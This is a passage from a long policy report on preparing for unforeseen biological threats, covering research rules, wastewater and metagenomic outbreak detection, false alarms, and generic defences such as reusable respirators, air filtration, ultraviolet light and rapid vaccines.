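AI developers face a similar drafting problem in their safety frameworks, in which they commit to extra safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Some frameworks distinguish help with known biological threats from help in creating novel ones.

Developers can test whether a model helps with known threats more easily than with unforeseen ones, because experts know what a correct answer looks like. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, uses questions that virologists wrote from experience. Nobody can write an answer key for a threat that no one has thought of, and trying to write one would mean inventing threats. Developers have to use indirect evidence, such as how well a model solves difficult but harmless biological problems that are new to it.

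It is also risky to assume that AI will help with known threats before it helps with novel ones. A specialised AI model designed new bacteria-infecting viruses in 2025, while that summer's general-purpose models gave novices no clear advantage at basic laboratory tasks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models and specialised biological tools as separate subjects for regulation, which seems sensible because the two have developed unevenly.

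The July policy on risky research treats designing an organism differently from building one. A proposal to make a dangerous organism falls under the policy even if the design came from a computer. Purely computational research does not fall under the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, though the White House will convene a group to monitor it. This spares much harmless software from review, but it means the formal check on a new design comes when somebody proposes to build it.

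### The case against broad rules

Broad wording can leave scientists unsure what is allowed. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the July policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The policy's text supports his concern. It tells researchers to consider "epistemic" risks but does not define them. One passage requires a review committee at every institution that receives federal life-science funding, while another requires one only where research might fall under the ban. Agencies were due to issue guidance by mid-November 2026, and much depends on how they resolve these points.

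Uncertainty also discourages research that the drafters may not have meant to stop. Huxiu quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying the policy is meant to chill all infectious-disease research. In 2025, while the policy was still being prepared, US agencies suspended 40 projects that might have involved dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions show how broadly officials in a hurry can interpret a general phrase, but they came from an interim order and do not show how the finished policy will work.

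ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, argues that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research that could help detect or treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Institutions must also pay for committees, annual training and record-keeping, even though many will never propose a dangerous experiment.

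Enforcement is also likely to be uneven, because institutions can disagree about an organism's likely consequences more easily than about whether it is on a list. Gillum and colleagues cite studies that found substantial differences in how US institutions interpret oversight requirements, depending on their expertise, money and attitudes to risk. Differences between countries are larger. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that countries have adopted DNA screening unevenly, often because governments have not yet considered it rather than because they oppose it.

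#### Keeping lists as a minimum

Governments can use both a list and a broad rule. The July policy leaves the select agent regulations in force, so a laboratory that holds anthrax still knows exactly what it must do. Drafters can also add examples to a general rule, as they did with mirror organisms. The examples make the rule clearer, as long as readers do not take them for a complete list.

Penalties could follow the same division. A prison sentence or a long funding ban suits a clear violation, such as holding a listed agent without permission. A broad rule could carry a lighter duty to stop and ask for a review. Under the July policy, a researcher who fails to "recognize and report" an unexpected danger can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, the same maximum as for someone who deliberately gives a false answer.

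#### A duty to report surprises

Researchers often cannot predict a dangerous result, but they may recognise one when they see it. Under the July policy, anyone whose federally funded work may have met the definition of dangerous research must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The Australian mousepox team did not expect its altered virus to be so deadly, but the deaths of the mice were obvious. A duty to report would have brought the result to officials before publication.

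For an organism that should never exist, such as a mirror bacterium, a report after the experiment would come too late. The threat of punishment could also discourage people from looking closely at an odd result. Protecting researchers who report honestly, even if late, would probably bring in more reports.

#### Fixed review dates

Both of the new US policies require a review at least every four years. If an important development is equally likely at any point in the cycle, the next review will come two years later on average. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the rules under a new screening law reviewed every two years, which would cut the average wait to one year.

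Writing a review date into a rule may not be enough to ensure that the review happens on time. The select agent list is due for review every two years, but the last round took more than four. A legislature could require officials to publish their reasons if they miss a deadline, or let a standing scientific group propose changes between reviews. Making the whole rule lapse would be riskier, because a delay would remove protection against widely recognised threats.

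### Well-meaning groups outside normal oversight

All these rules work best for people who already deal with regulators. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (Centre for the Governance of AI, August 2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman draw attention to those who do not. They expect AI to increase the number of people doing advanced biology, including hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers without biosafety staff. They use the term "gray zone" actors for those in these groups who handle dangerous materials at or beyond the edges of normal oversight, with harmless or unclear intentions.

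The four drafting approaches could easily miss such a group. It has no hostile purpose, its organism may not be on a list, and it may have no reviewer to assess its experiments or their properties. If it takes no federal money, the July policy does not bind it either.

Sudarshan and Hersman argue that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should do more to prevent accidents, which are more frequent but usually less severe. They recommend four early steps:

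- require proof of biosafety standards before giving people access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities, or to other controlled tools
- create a central register of accidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI
- have insurers, funders and investors consider biosafety standards
- set containment standards for automated laboratories, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for human review

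Several of these steps would apply to a gray zone group only if it needs something from somebody else, such as insurance, money or access to a model. The register is the most useful of the four for unforeseen threats, because staff could report a near miss with an organism that nobody had listed. The select agent programme also collects reports of losses and releases, but only for agents on its list.

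Good containment can also protect people from an organism whose danger nobody has recognised. But staff will probably use too little containment if they think the organism is harmless. GovAI accepts that biosafety cannot replace targeted measures against the most catastrophic risks. Mirror bacteria would be among those risks, since a single escape might be irreversible.

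## Detecting an outbreak that no test was built for

If a dangerous organism gets past the rules without any scientific early warning, health authorities have to detect its spread while few people have it. Most of their laboratory tests will not help, because each one detects only a target chosen in advance.

### Why an ordinary test misses a new organism

The standard laboratory test for a virus is PCR (polymerase chain reaction). To design a test, scientists pick a stretch of the virus's genetic material and make short pieces of DNA, called primers, that attach to it. If a patient's sample contains that stretch, the reaction copies it until there is enough to measure. If the patient has an unrelated virus instead, the primers have nothing to attach to, and the negative result doesn't tell the doctor what is making the patient ill.

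*U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) compares PCR-based methods with two broader ones, hybrid capture and metagenomic sequencing. Hybrid capture picks out genetic material only from a panel of known pathogens, though the panel can be long. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so in theory it can detect a pathogen nobody has seen before. It costs more and usually takes at least several days, whereas PCR-based methods are the fastest and most sensitive for a known target.

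Specialists call a method agent-agnostic if it works without anyone knowing in advance which organism to look for. Metagenomic sequencing is a recent example, and a doctor noticing something unusual is a much older one.

### Reports of unusual illness

In 1981 doctors in Los Angeles reported a rare pneumonia in five previously healthy young men. This was the first published report of what became known as AIDS, and the doctors made it without a test for HIV or even knowing that the virus existed. But HIV had been circulating undetected for decades by then, partly because it takes years to make people seriously ill. Reports from doctors will come late for any disease with a long silent period. They may also come late if the symptoms resemble flu, because doctors see so many patients with those symptoms every winter.

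One hospital may see only a single strange case, so somebody has to compare reports from many hospitals. Hospitals could report how many patients have severe infections but test negative on every standard test. A rise in that number would be a warning even if nobody could explain it. Vets and plant inspectors could keep similar counts, since Adalja and colleagues think surveillance neglects the link between animal and human disease.

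### Sequencing patients' samples

A hospital can also use metagenomic sequencing on a sample from a patient with an unexplained illness. A sample from the site of an infection usually contains much more of the pathogen than sewage does, and doctors can ask the patient further questions. But someone must first become ill enough to see a doctor, who must then order the test.

Britain's mSCAPE programme uses metagenomic data from patients for public health surveillance. *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026) names it as one of two promising programmes. The other, an American programme, was still a budget request.

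### Wastewater and travellers

Sewage can carry traces of pathogens from anyone connected to the sewer, including people with no symptoms. Scientists found poliovirus in sewage in the 1930s, and more than 70 countries have included wastewater in their plans for tracking COVID-19. Most of this work is targeted, meaning that it tests for specific pathogens chosen in advance. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues say in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* that health agencies have made little use of untargeted sequencing, mainly because of doubts about its sensitivity and cost.

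Adalja and colleagues report that in the US, too, most surveillance programmes use PCR to look for expected diseases such as measles and flu. CDC did spend about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025. The money paid for some 1,500 sampling sites covering 45 percent of the population, along with airport programmes and research, and came to a little over $2 a year for each person covered.

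A coalition of university laboratories and the nonprofit SecureBio runs CASPER, the main untargeted network. Its data paper, *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), covers 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, software raises an alert if a sample contains a known pathogen of concern or shows signs of genetic engineering. The software once flagged an engineered virus that turned out to be a harmless one from nearby vaccine development.

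Lungfish (2026), an overlapping network of more than 20 sites, says it found measles in wastewater in two states before anyone had reported a case. Untargeted sequencing has also found unexpected viruses. According to PREreview's summary, a study of 78 weekly samples found H5N1 bird flu in spring 2024 and, one winter, a predominance of influenza C, which doctors rarely test for.

At some US airports, CDC collects wastewater from aircraft and nasal swabs from volunteers arriving from abroad. CBS News reported that the aircraft programme operated at four of the country's estimated 333 international airports. The government's 2027 budget request includes money for Biothreat Radar, which would use metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry and aim for results within 24 hours. NOTUS's *RFK Jr. Touted a CDC Biosurveillance Program That Doesn’t Appear to Exist* reported that the health secretary had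 already cited the system as an achievement.

SecureBio also collects swabs from people in public places around Boston. A swab from an infected person is easier to analyse than sewage, but the programme has to swab an infected person by chance. If one person in 10,000 is infected, 1,000 random swabs have about a 10 percent chance of including an infected person. At one in 1,000, the chance is 63 percent.

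### From a sewer to a decision

Countries and states divide the work differently. The table shows one reasonable arrangement for a weekly wastewater programme.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Staff at a treatment plant collect sewage over 24 hours | The health department and the utility choose the sites and the schedule |
| Sequencing | Technicians extract the genetic material and read it | The laboratory director decides how much to sequence and how to check for contamination |
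| Analysis | Software removes human data and compares the rest with known genomes | The programme's analysts decide what counts as an alert |
| Confirmation | A second laboratory tests what is left of the sample | The programme's lead scientist decides whether the finding is real |
| Assessment | Epidemiologists ask hospitals and vets about unusual illness | The chief epidemiologist decides how worrying the finding is |
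| Action | Hospitals start testing patients and officials inform the public | The health officer with legal authority decides what to do and when to stop |

Assessing a detection depends heavily on local knowledge. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the example of anthrax in the sewage of Uvalde, Texas, which would be unsurprising because the bacterium is common in the environment there. Japanese encephalitis virus in Miami would deserve an investigation. Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error, so officials should order a retest before doing anything else. A laboratory that sequences all the genetic material in a sample may also find a select agent it was not looking for, and must then follow the federal reporting rules.

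With weekly sampling, the next sample is taken on average three and a half days after a virus becomes detectable. If sequencing and analysis take another five days, and infections double every five days, the number of infected people will have more than tripled by the time the result is available.

### How many people would be infected before an alert

Grimm and colleagues combined sewage data from four earlier studies, three American and one Danish, with estimates of how many local people had each virus. They calculated how much one site would have to spend each year to collect 100 reads (short stretches of sequence) from a new virus before it had infected a given share of the population. The ranges below come from the American studies.

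| Type of virus and method | Yearly cost to detect it by 1 infection in 100 people | Yearly cost to detect it by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, with a panel of known respiratory viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

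Norovirus is cheap to find because it infects the gut and people shed large amounts of it into the sewer. The hybrid-capture panel makes a respiratory virus much cheaper to find, but only if the virus is one of the roughly 40 on the panel. Grimm and colleagues warn that the panel may make unexpected viruses harder to detect.

The ranges are wide because sewers and laboratory methods differ. When 1 percent of people caught COVID-19 in a week, the expected number of reads from the virus ranged from less than one per billion to about 240 per billion, depending on the study. CASPER typically collects about a billion pairs of reads per sample. If a site collected that many each week, it would detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 after about 0.4 percent of people had caught it, based on the most favourable study, or 1.7 percent, based on the next. Based on the third, the site would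 never reach 100 reads from the virus. CASPER's newer methods may do better.

Some detections have involved far fewer infections. Adalja and colleagues say that CASPER picked up a single case of measles in Cook County, Illinois. But Shafer (2026), in *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*, reports that wastewater revealed only one of two unrelated cases in Wisconsin. Detecting so few infections depends partly on luck. The Brown University Pandemic Center notes that scientists still do not know how wastewater readings relate to the number of infections, and that few studies have rigorously examined whether monitoring is worth its cost.

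### What an earlier alert is worth

Suppose a new virus is spreading in a city of one million people and infections double every five days. A system that detects the virus once 1 in 1,000 people is infected raises the alarm at 1,000 infections, while one that can detect it at 1 in 10,000 raises the alarm at 100. Infections grow tenfold in about 3.3 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10), so the more sensitive system raises the alarm about 17 days earlier. If infections doubled every two days, the alarm would come only about a week earlier.

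The two columns of costs above are a hundredfold apart, which is about 33 days of growth at the same rate. A site would pay about $1.8 million more a year for that extra month, on the most favourable untargeted estimate for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19.

The extra days help only if officials act on them. If they respond to the 100 infections at once and lengthen the doubling time to ten days, the city will have about 320 infections after 17 days instead of 1,000. If they spend the 17 days deciding, the city will be no better off than one that used the cheaper system and responded immediately. An early alert also gives a government time to bring out protective equipment and start work on vaccines.

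Not every city needs the expensive system, because once one place raises an alert, the others know what to test for. National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) describes how this worked for the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. WHO named it a variant of concern on 26 November 2021, before the US had confirmed a case, and American wastewater programmes were able to test for it specifically. Even so, Omicron was dominant in the US by the end of December. Omicron was also a favourable case, because laboratories everywhere were already testing for the original virus. Still, money would probably be better spent on deep sequencing at a few sites and cheap PCR at many than on moderate sequencing everywhere.

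### False alarms

In 2025 a contractor sequencing US wastewater found fragments of the COVID-19 virus together with what looked like synthetic genetic material, and told health officials that it could not rule out something malicious. The report arrived just before a holiday weekend, was full of jargon, and left out how the sample had been collected. Officials needed several days and urgent help from experts to establish that the material was a contaminant from the laboratory.

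False alarms like this will be common in any large programme. If 200 sites each send a sample every week, and one sample in 1,000 produces a false alarm, the programme will have about ten false alarms a year. If a real outbreak of something unfamiliar occurs once a decade, only about one alarm in 100 will be real. An independent retest that wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms, and never misses a real outbreak, would raise the share of confirmed alarms that are real to about one in six. The retest should use material left over from the original sample where possible, because infections would grow 2.6-fold during a week's wait for a new one. But a retest of leftover material would not detect contamination from the original collection, so the programme should collect a new sample as well.

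A correct detection can also be misinterpreted. During the 2024 outbreak of H5N1 in dairy cows, several wastewater sites detected H5 flu, and health departments spent heavily looking for human cases. The virus had come from milk processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security calls this a failure of interpretation, while Adalja and colleagues, from the same centre, say wastewater gave an early signal of how the virus was spreading among herds. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the test could detect the virus but could not show whether it came from people or cattle.

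### Sequences that match nothing

Analysts identify most sequences by comparing them with databases of known genomes. Those databases are incomplete, and sewage is full of bacteria that nobody has described, so a sequence without a match is usually harmless and an alert for every one would be useless. CASPER's automated alerts are therefore limited to patterns that somebody has specified, although the stored data are much broader. When laboratories learn of a new pathogen, they can search those data again to help find out when and where it first appeared, but this comes too late for the first alert.

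Analysts could also look for any unidentified sequence that becomes steadily more common in several cities at once. They could do this without a match, but would need several weeks of comparable data from each site. Adalja and colleagues found that American programmes differ in how they collect, sequence and report samples, which makes such comparisons difficult.

### Coverage, privacy and money

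Even when its funding was highest, the US network covered less than half the population. Adalja and colleagues report that some programmes have no connection to the local health officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and that in some cases the cities nearest an airport do not routinely receive the airport's results.

Untargeted sequencing also picks up human DNA. rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* suggests pooling travellers' swabs before sequencing them and removing human data before sharing the results. These steps would protect individuals, but not a neighbourhood whose sewage suggested high rates of HIV or drug use. The risk is greater for small sites such as a single hospital, so a programme should decide in advance who can see those sites' results and for what purpose.

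Unstable funding may be a more immediate threat. CDC's spending on genomic surveillance fell from about $360 million a year to $155 million in fiscal year 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. ASM warned that CDC had used up its emergency funds for wastewater monitoring and would have no money for the national programme after 30 September 2026. Monitoring continued under a new testing contract awarded on 28 September, but CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) reported that data from about 200 sites would stop briefly while testing restarted. An outbreak that began during such a gap could double in size several times before anyone noticed.

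CASPER depends largely on philanthropy, particularly from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that first investigated mirror life. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes that the US government spend up to $100 million a year on its own metagenomic system. That is more than the entire 2027 request for genomic surveillance, so funding the system without new money would mean closing sites that health departments use every week for measles and flu.

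### Alerts without a response plan

BioWatch, a US programme that has sampled the air in major cities for biological agents since 2003, shows what can happen when officials receive alerts they cannot use. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, false positives made state and local partners lose trust in the programme, and the lack of agreed decision-making procedures hindered the response. The centre fears that metagenomic programmes will repeat these problems because officials will either fail to act on reports they do not understand or overreact to them.

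It recommends sorting findings into levels of concern, each with its own actions, and agreeing in advance who receives a report and who has authority to act. For example, a single unconfirmed finding might lead only to a retest, while one confirmed in two cities might require hospitals to sequence samples from patients with unexplained pneumonia. Officials would also have draft statements ready, including one for a false alarm.

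PulseNet, the US network that traces outbreaks of food poisoning, is a more encouraging precedent. It introduced whole-genome sequencing in phases, together with common methods, shared data and trained staff in the states. The centre cites an estimate that the network prevents 270,000 illnesses and saves $500 million a year. PulseNet deals with familiar bacteria, though, and its staff get constant practice. People who monitor for unfamiliar threats may wait years for a real one, so they need exercises to stay ready.

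### What every detector assumes

Agent-agnostic methods still depend on assumptions about the target. Collecting doctors' reports works only if the illness stands out, and wastewater monitoring works only if people shed the organism into the sewer. Sequencing works only if the organism's genetic material has the same basic chemistry as that of known life. A programme is safer if it combines methods with different assumptions, which is a good reason to keep collecting doctors' reports however good sequencing becomes.

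Mirror bacteria would not fit the assumption about chemistry. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026), in *Circularly polarised luminescence (CPL) as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, propose looking for them with light. A scientist would add fluorescent dyes to a sample and measure the light they give off, which can twist like a corkscrew. The direction of the twist can show whether the surrounding molecules are left- or right-handed, so a mirror cell should produce the opposite signal to an ordinary one. The researchers suggest using several dyes together to avoid false positives. They think a suitable microscope could identify a single mirror cell, and that cameras could inspect materials on the spot.

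Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, that the proposal had appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* and that the team had not yet run any tests. The method no longer assumes that life has the usual handedness, but it still assumes that mirror life would otherwise have the same chemistry as ordinary life. Someone also has to suspect a sample and examine it, so the method would be more useful for checking a suspicion than for monitoring a whole city. The researchers next plan to try the dyes on ordinary cells, which should give the same signals in reverse.

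## Choosing defences before the threat is known

People who receive an early alert about an unfamiliar organism need protection that works before anyone has identified it. A government can prepare such protection by blocking routes of infection that many threats share. For example, a good enough air filter would stop both a new flu virus and a mirror bacterium, even though the two would have almost nothing in common biologically.

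Governments spend much of their money on more specific defences. *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), from ASPR, the US agency for health emergencies, describes how officials choose them. Security and intelligence agencies assess what adversaries might do, and other specialists consider where a new pathogen could emerge. The government designates the greatest dangers "priority threats", and agencies then work on countermeasures for them. After the attacks of September 2001, the US bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. The vaccine would be invaluable in a smallpox outbreak but of little use against most other diseases.

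### The four pillars plan

Andrew Snyder-Beattie's team at Coefficient Giving set out a more general approach in *The Four Pillars* (2025). They think working through a list of pathogens is a good way to prepare for natural diseases but will fail against a determined attacker. Most lists would have left out mirror bacteria, and an attacker may find a way around a drug or vaccine, as the Soviet weapons programme tried to do.

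One argument is that the problem becomes much simpler if defenders concentrate on how a pathogen enters the body. There are only a few routes, and inhalation is the hardest to protect against. People can boil water and wash surfaces, but they have to keep breathing, and the lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes. Rich countries have largely controlled waterborne diseases, but they still have pandemics of respiratory disease.

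Shulman, whom the plan credits, had earlier made a similar case for physical barriers and sterilisation. He noted that such defences also have little potential for misuse. People can justify buying them without describing a new danger, which avoids most of the information hazards of studying a particular threat.

The plan sets targets for three of its four pillars:

| Pillar | Target for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost |
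|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most of the world's critical workers can get a reusable respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the US |
| Cleaner buildings ("biohardening") | Ordinary people with a guidebook can retrofit a building within two weeks, cutting exposure by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| Detection | The world recognises any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it | Under $100 million a year |
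| Medical countermeasures | None set | None given |

The first three are meant to keep power stations, waterworks and hospitals running while scientists develop the fourth, a treatment or vaccine. The detection target is to notice a pathogen once about 0.1 percent of people have caught it, assuming infections double every three days. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year the main American network would be able to detect one once about 1 percent had caught it, roughly ten days later than the target.

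Scharfman and Strahle (2026) use the framework as one basis for their own plan in *Biosecurity Strategy*, written for the training organisation BlueDot Impact. They say the measures exist but there are no teams to deploy them.

### Reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a rubbery mask with replaceable filters. A typical one lets in less than 1 percent of the particles in the air, which gives it a protection factor of 100. Some models also filter exhaled air. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear one of these, the combined factor is 100 × 100, or 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks that would stop even measles, because there is a limit to how many particles a person can exhale.

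Wearers get this much protection only while the mask is on and fits. If a worker takes it off for 5 percent of the time spent in contaminated air, total exposure is about 6 percent of what it would be without a mask, and the protection factor falls from 100 to about 17, so the plan also needs clean rooms where people can eat and sleep. Beards break the seal, and moisture builds up inside the mask. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that his team had yet to find out how well the masks fit after eight or ten hours.

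There is still a strong case for stockpiling reusable respirators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* calculates that the 540 million disposable N95 masks in the US national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted 50 million essential workers about ten days, at one mask a day. One reusable respirator can last a worker for a whole pandemic, and an equivalent stock takes up about 1.5 percent of the warehouse space that N95s need.

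The plan's estimate of $500 million for 30 million respirators is optimistic. It assumes a price of less than $17 each, but the Federation of American Scientists gives a typical price of $20 to $40, which would bring the total to between $600 million and $1.2 billion. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers could get the price down to $10, for example by using food-grade silicone instead of medical-grade. Estimates of how many American workers would need a respirator also vary, from 12 million to 45 million.

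Large purchases have been slow to come. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large order, from the US Department of Defense. Coefficient Giving says in its *Request for Proposals* that it has supported ProEquip, an organisation working on a stockpile for critical infrastructure workers. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic*, most stockpiled respiratory equipment is still disposable.

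### Air filtration and ultraviolet light

High-efficiency (HEPA) filters can remove up to 99 percent of the COVID-19 virus from the air, but it is less clear how many infections they prevent. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (2026), by Alastair Hay and colleagues, compares 48 British care homes that were given portable filters with 47 that had none. The study followed more than 1,100 residents. The filters did not reduce winter respiratory infections, antibiotic use or staff absence.

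In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes*, several air-quality specialists said the trial was a poor test of filtration. Staff mostly ran the machines on the lowest setting because of the noise, and one resident kept switching off the nearest machine to save electricity. The researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters were on at least 20 percent of the time. Two of the specialists calculated that the filters cleaned the air in a room once or twice an hour, compared with the five times that CDC recommends.

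Hay replied that the trial shows what filters are likely to achieve in real care homes, where keeping equipment running is difficult. A government that only hands out filters should therefore not count on much benefit, though the trial does not show that well-run filtration fails.

Germicidal ultraviolet lamps kill microbes in the air and need less attention from staff. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), tested them in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two zones and ran the lamps in one zone for six weeks. After a two-week break they switched zones, and repeated this over 110 weeks. Zones averaged 3.81 infections per period with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a 9 percent reduction, but the result was compatible with anything from a 23 percent reduction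 to a 9 percent increase.

A second analysis, not planned at the start, found 12.2 percent fewer infections a week with the lamps on. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, emphasise this result. The planned analysis is better evidence, because researchers who try several methods are more likely to find a difference by chance. But the trial was designed to detect a 50 percent reduction, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The bedrooms also had no lamps.

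Many advocates prefer far-UVC, ultraviolet light intended to be safe for people in occupied rooms. Evidence on it is accumulating slowly, according to *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a report by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity. No single regulator approves the lamps, so no company wants to pay for the expensive trials that hospitals and other cautious buyers would expect. Snyder-Beattie sees ultraviolet light as part of a longer-term plan because he doubts that anyone could install it everywhere within two years.

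For an emergency before then, his team is looking at materials that are already abundant. One is triethylene glycol, a chemical used in natural gas processing whose vapour kills microbes. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that glycol vapour cut airborne microbes by a factor of about 10,000, but Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of only about 30 in a real building, because air flows in and out. He also wants more research on the effects of breathing it for long periods. He estimates about 60 percent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter. Most of this is still at the planning stage, and he told 80,000 Hours that nobody was working on it full-time.

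### Vaccines for viruses nobody has met

A broad-spectrum vaccine would protect against many related viruses, including some that scientists have not discovered. Another approach is to prepare to make a new vaccine quickly. The 100 Days Mission takes this approach, aiming to have safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days of a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is working towards the vaccine goal by studying whole families of viruses and preparing production methods that manufacturers can quickly switch to a new target.

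In May 2026 WHO declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus. No approved vaccine existed for it. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that after 100 days two vaccines were in Phase 1 trials, the first stage of testing in people, and larger trials were being prepared. The mission's goal was therefore still some way off, though some steps had been fast. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses within two weeks of receiving the materials, and one type of vaccine reached its first trial in half the time it had taken during the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak.

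Some of the delay came from arranging transport and cross-border agreements, even though laboratories already had blood samples from survivors and the means to analyse them. Governments could negotiate such agreements before knowing which virus they will be needed for.

The outbreak may also show how broadly an existing vaccine can protect. Health authorities have set aside 20,000 doses of Ervebo, a vaccine against the most common Ebola virus, for a trial against Bundibugyo. WHO's advisers think a vaccine made specifically for Bundibugyo will probably work best. If it is hard to make one vaccine that protects against two such closely related viruses, it will be harder still to make one for a whole family.

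Bundibugyo was also a fairly easy case, because researchers had spent more than a decade working on its relatives. Lucera, who directs strategy at CEPI, points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that the 100 days begin only after somebody has detected and characterised the threat. Even 100 days may be too long. Snyder-Beattie notes that the Omicron variant infected about 80 percent of China's population within six weeks, which is why he wants masks ready first.

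CEPI is seeking $2.5 billion for its work from 2027 to 2031, according to GloPID-R's *CEPI Launch of CEPI 3.0*. The 100 Days Mission's fifth progress report, published in January 2026, warned of fragile systems, uneven investment and a stagnating product pipeline, according to ANRS MIE's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission* (2026).

### What each defence assumes

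| Defence | Assumption about the threat | Against an unfamiliar respiratory virus | Against mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | It enters mainly through the lungs | Strong, if people wear them | Uncertain, because the amount in outdoor air might be too high |
| Air filtration | It reaches people through indoor air | Useful, but weaker at close range | Essential for rooms where people take their masks off |
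| Germicidal ultraviolet | It spends long enough in the light to be damaged | Useful in shared rooms | Should work, because the light damages mirror molecules too |
| Broad-spectrum vaccine | It belongs to a family that scientists have studied | Helpful only if the virus has known relatives | None |
| Vaccine within 100 days | Somebody identifies it early, and a vaccine can raise immunity to it | Probably strong, but late | Doubtful, and would need a different kind of vaccine |

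Physical defences depend less than vaccines on assumptions about biology, but more on people's behaviour. A vaccinated person does not have to remember to do anything each day. The best argument for combining physical defences with vaccines is that they are likely to fail for different reasons.

### A budget example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. The specific measure prevents 90 percent of the harm from threats on the official list and none from other threats. The generic measure prevents 50 percent of the harm from listed and unlisted threats alike.

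If listed threats account for 70 of every 100 units of expected harm, the specific measure prevents 63 units and the generic one prevents 50. If listed threats account for only half, the specific measure prevents 45 and the generic one still prevents 50. The two prevent equal harm when 0.9 × (1 − u) = 0.5, where u is the share of expected harm from unlisted threats. The generic measure is therefore better when u is above about 44 percent.

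The answer depends heavily on how well the generic measure works:

| Harm the generic measure prevents | Unlisted share above which it is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 10% | 89% |

The bottom row is close to the result of the Australian ultraviolet trial. If generic defences are usually that weak, a government would have to believe that nearly all the danger lies outside its list before choosing a generic defence over a good specific one. Nobody can measure that share, so research money is better spent on testing how well a mask or filter works.

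But most governments already have some defences. Suppose the government in the 70–30 case has already bought the specific measure. That leaves 7 units of harm from listed threats and 30 from unlisted ones. A second specific measure that cuts the remaining listed harm by 90 percent would prevent 6.3 units. A generic measure would prevent 18.5 units if it cuts all remaining harm by 50 percent, 11.1 if it cuts it by 30 percent and 3.7 if it cuts it by 10 percent. A country that has already spent heavily on defences against listed threats should therefore usually buy a generic measure next, unless that measure is very weak.

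The example also makes the specific measure look better than it is, because it assumes that one purchase covers the whole list, when in practice each disease tends to need its own vaccine or drug. On the other hand, the generic measure might do worst in the most extreme events, which could account for most of the expected harm.

### The case against generic defences

Stockpiles expire, and officials lose interest in them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many states have been discarding protective equipment they bought in 2020 as it expires. According to ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), the national stockpile is concentrating on specialised medical products, while a federal programme helps states and local governments build their own stocks. The supply of generic equipment could therefore come to depend on state and local governments, even though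 many states have been discarding theirs.

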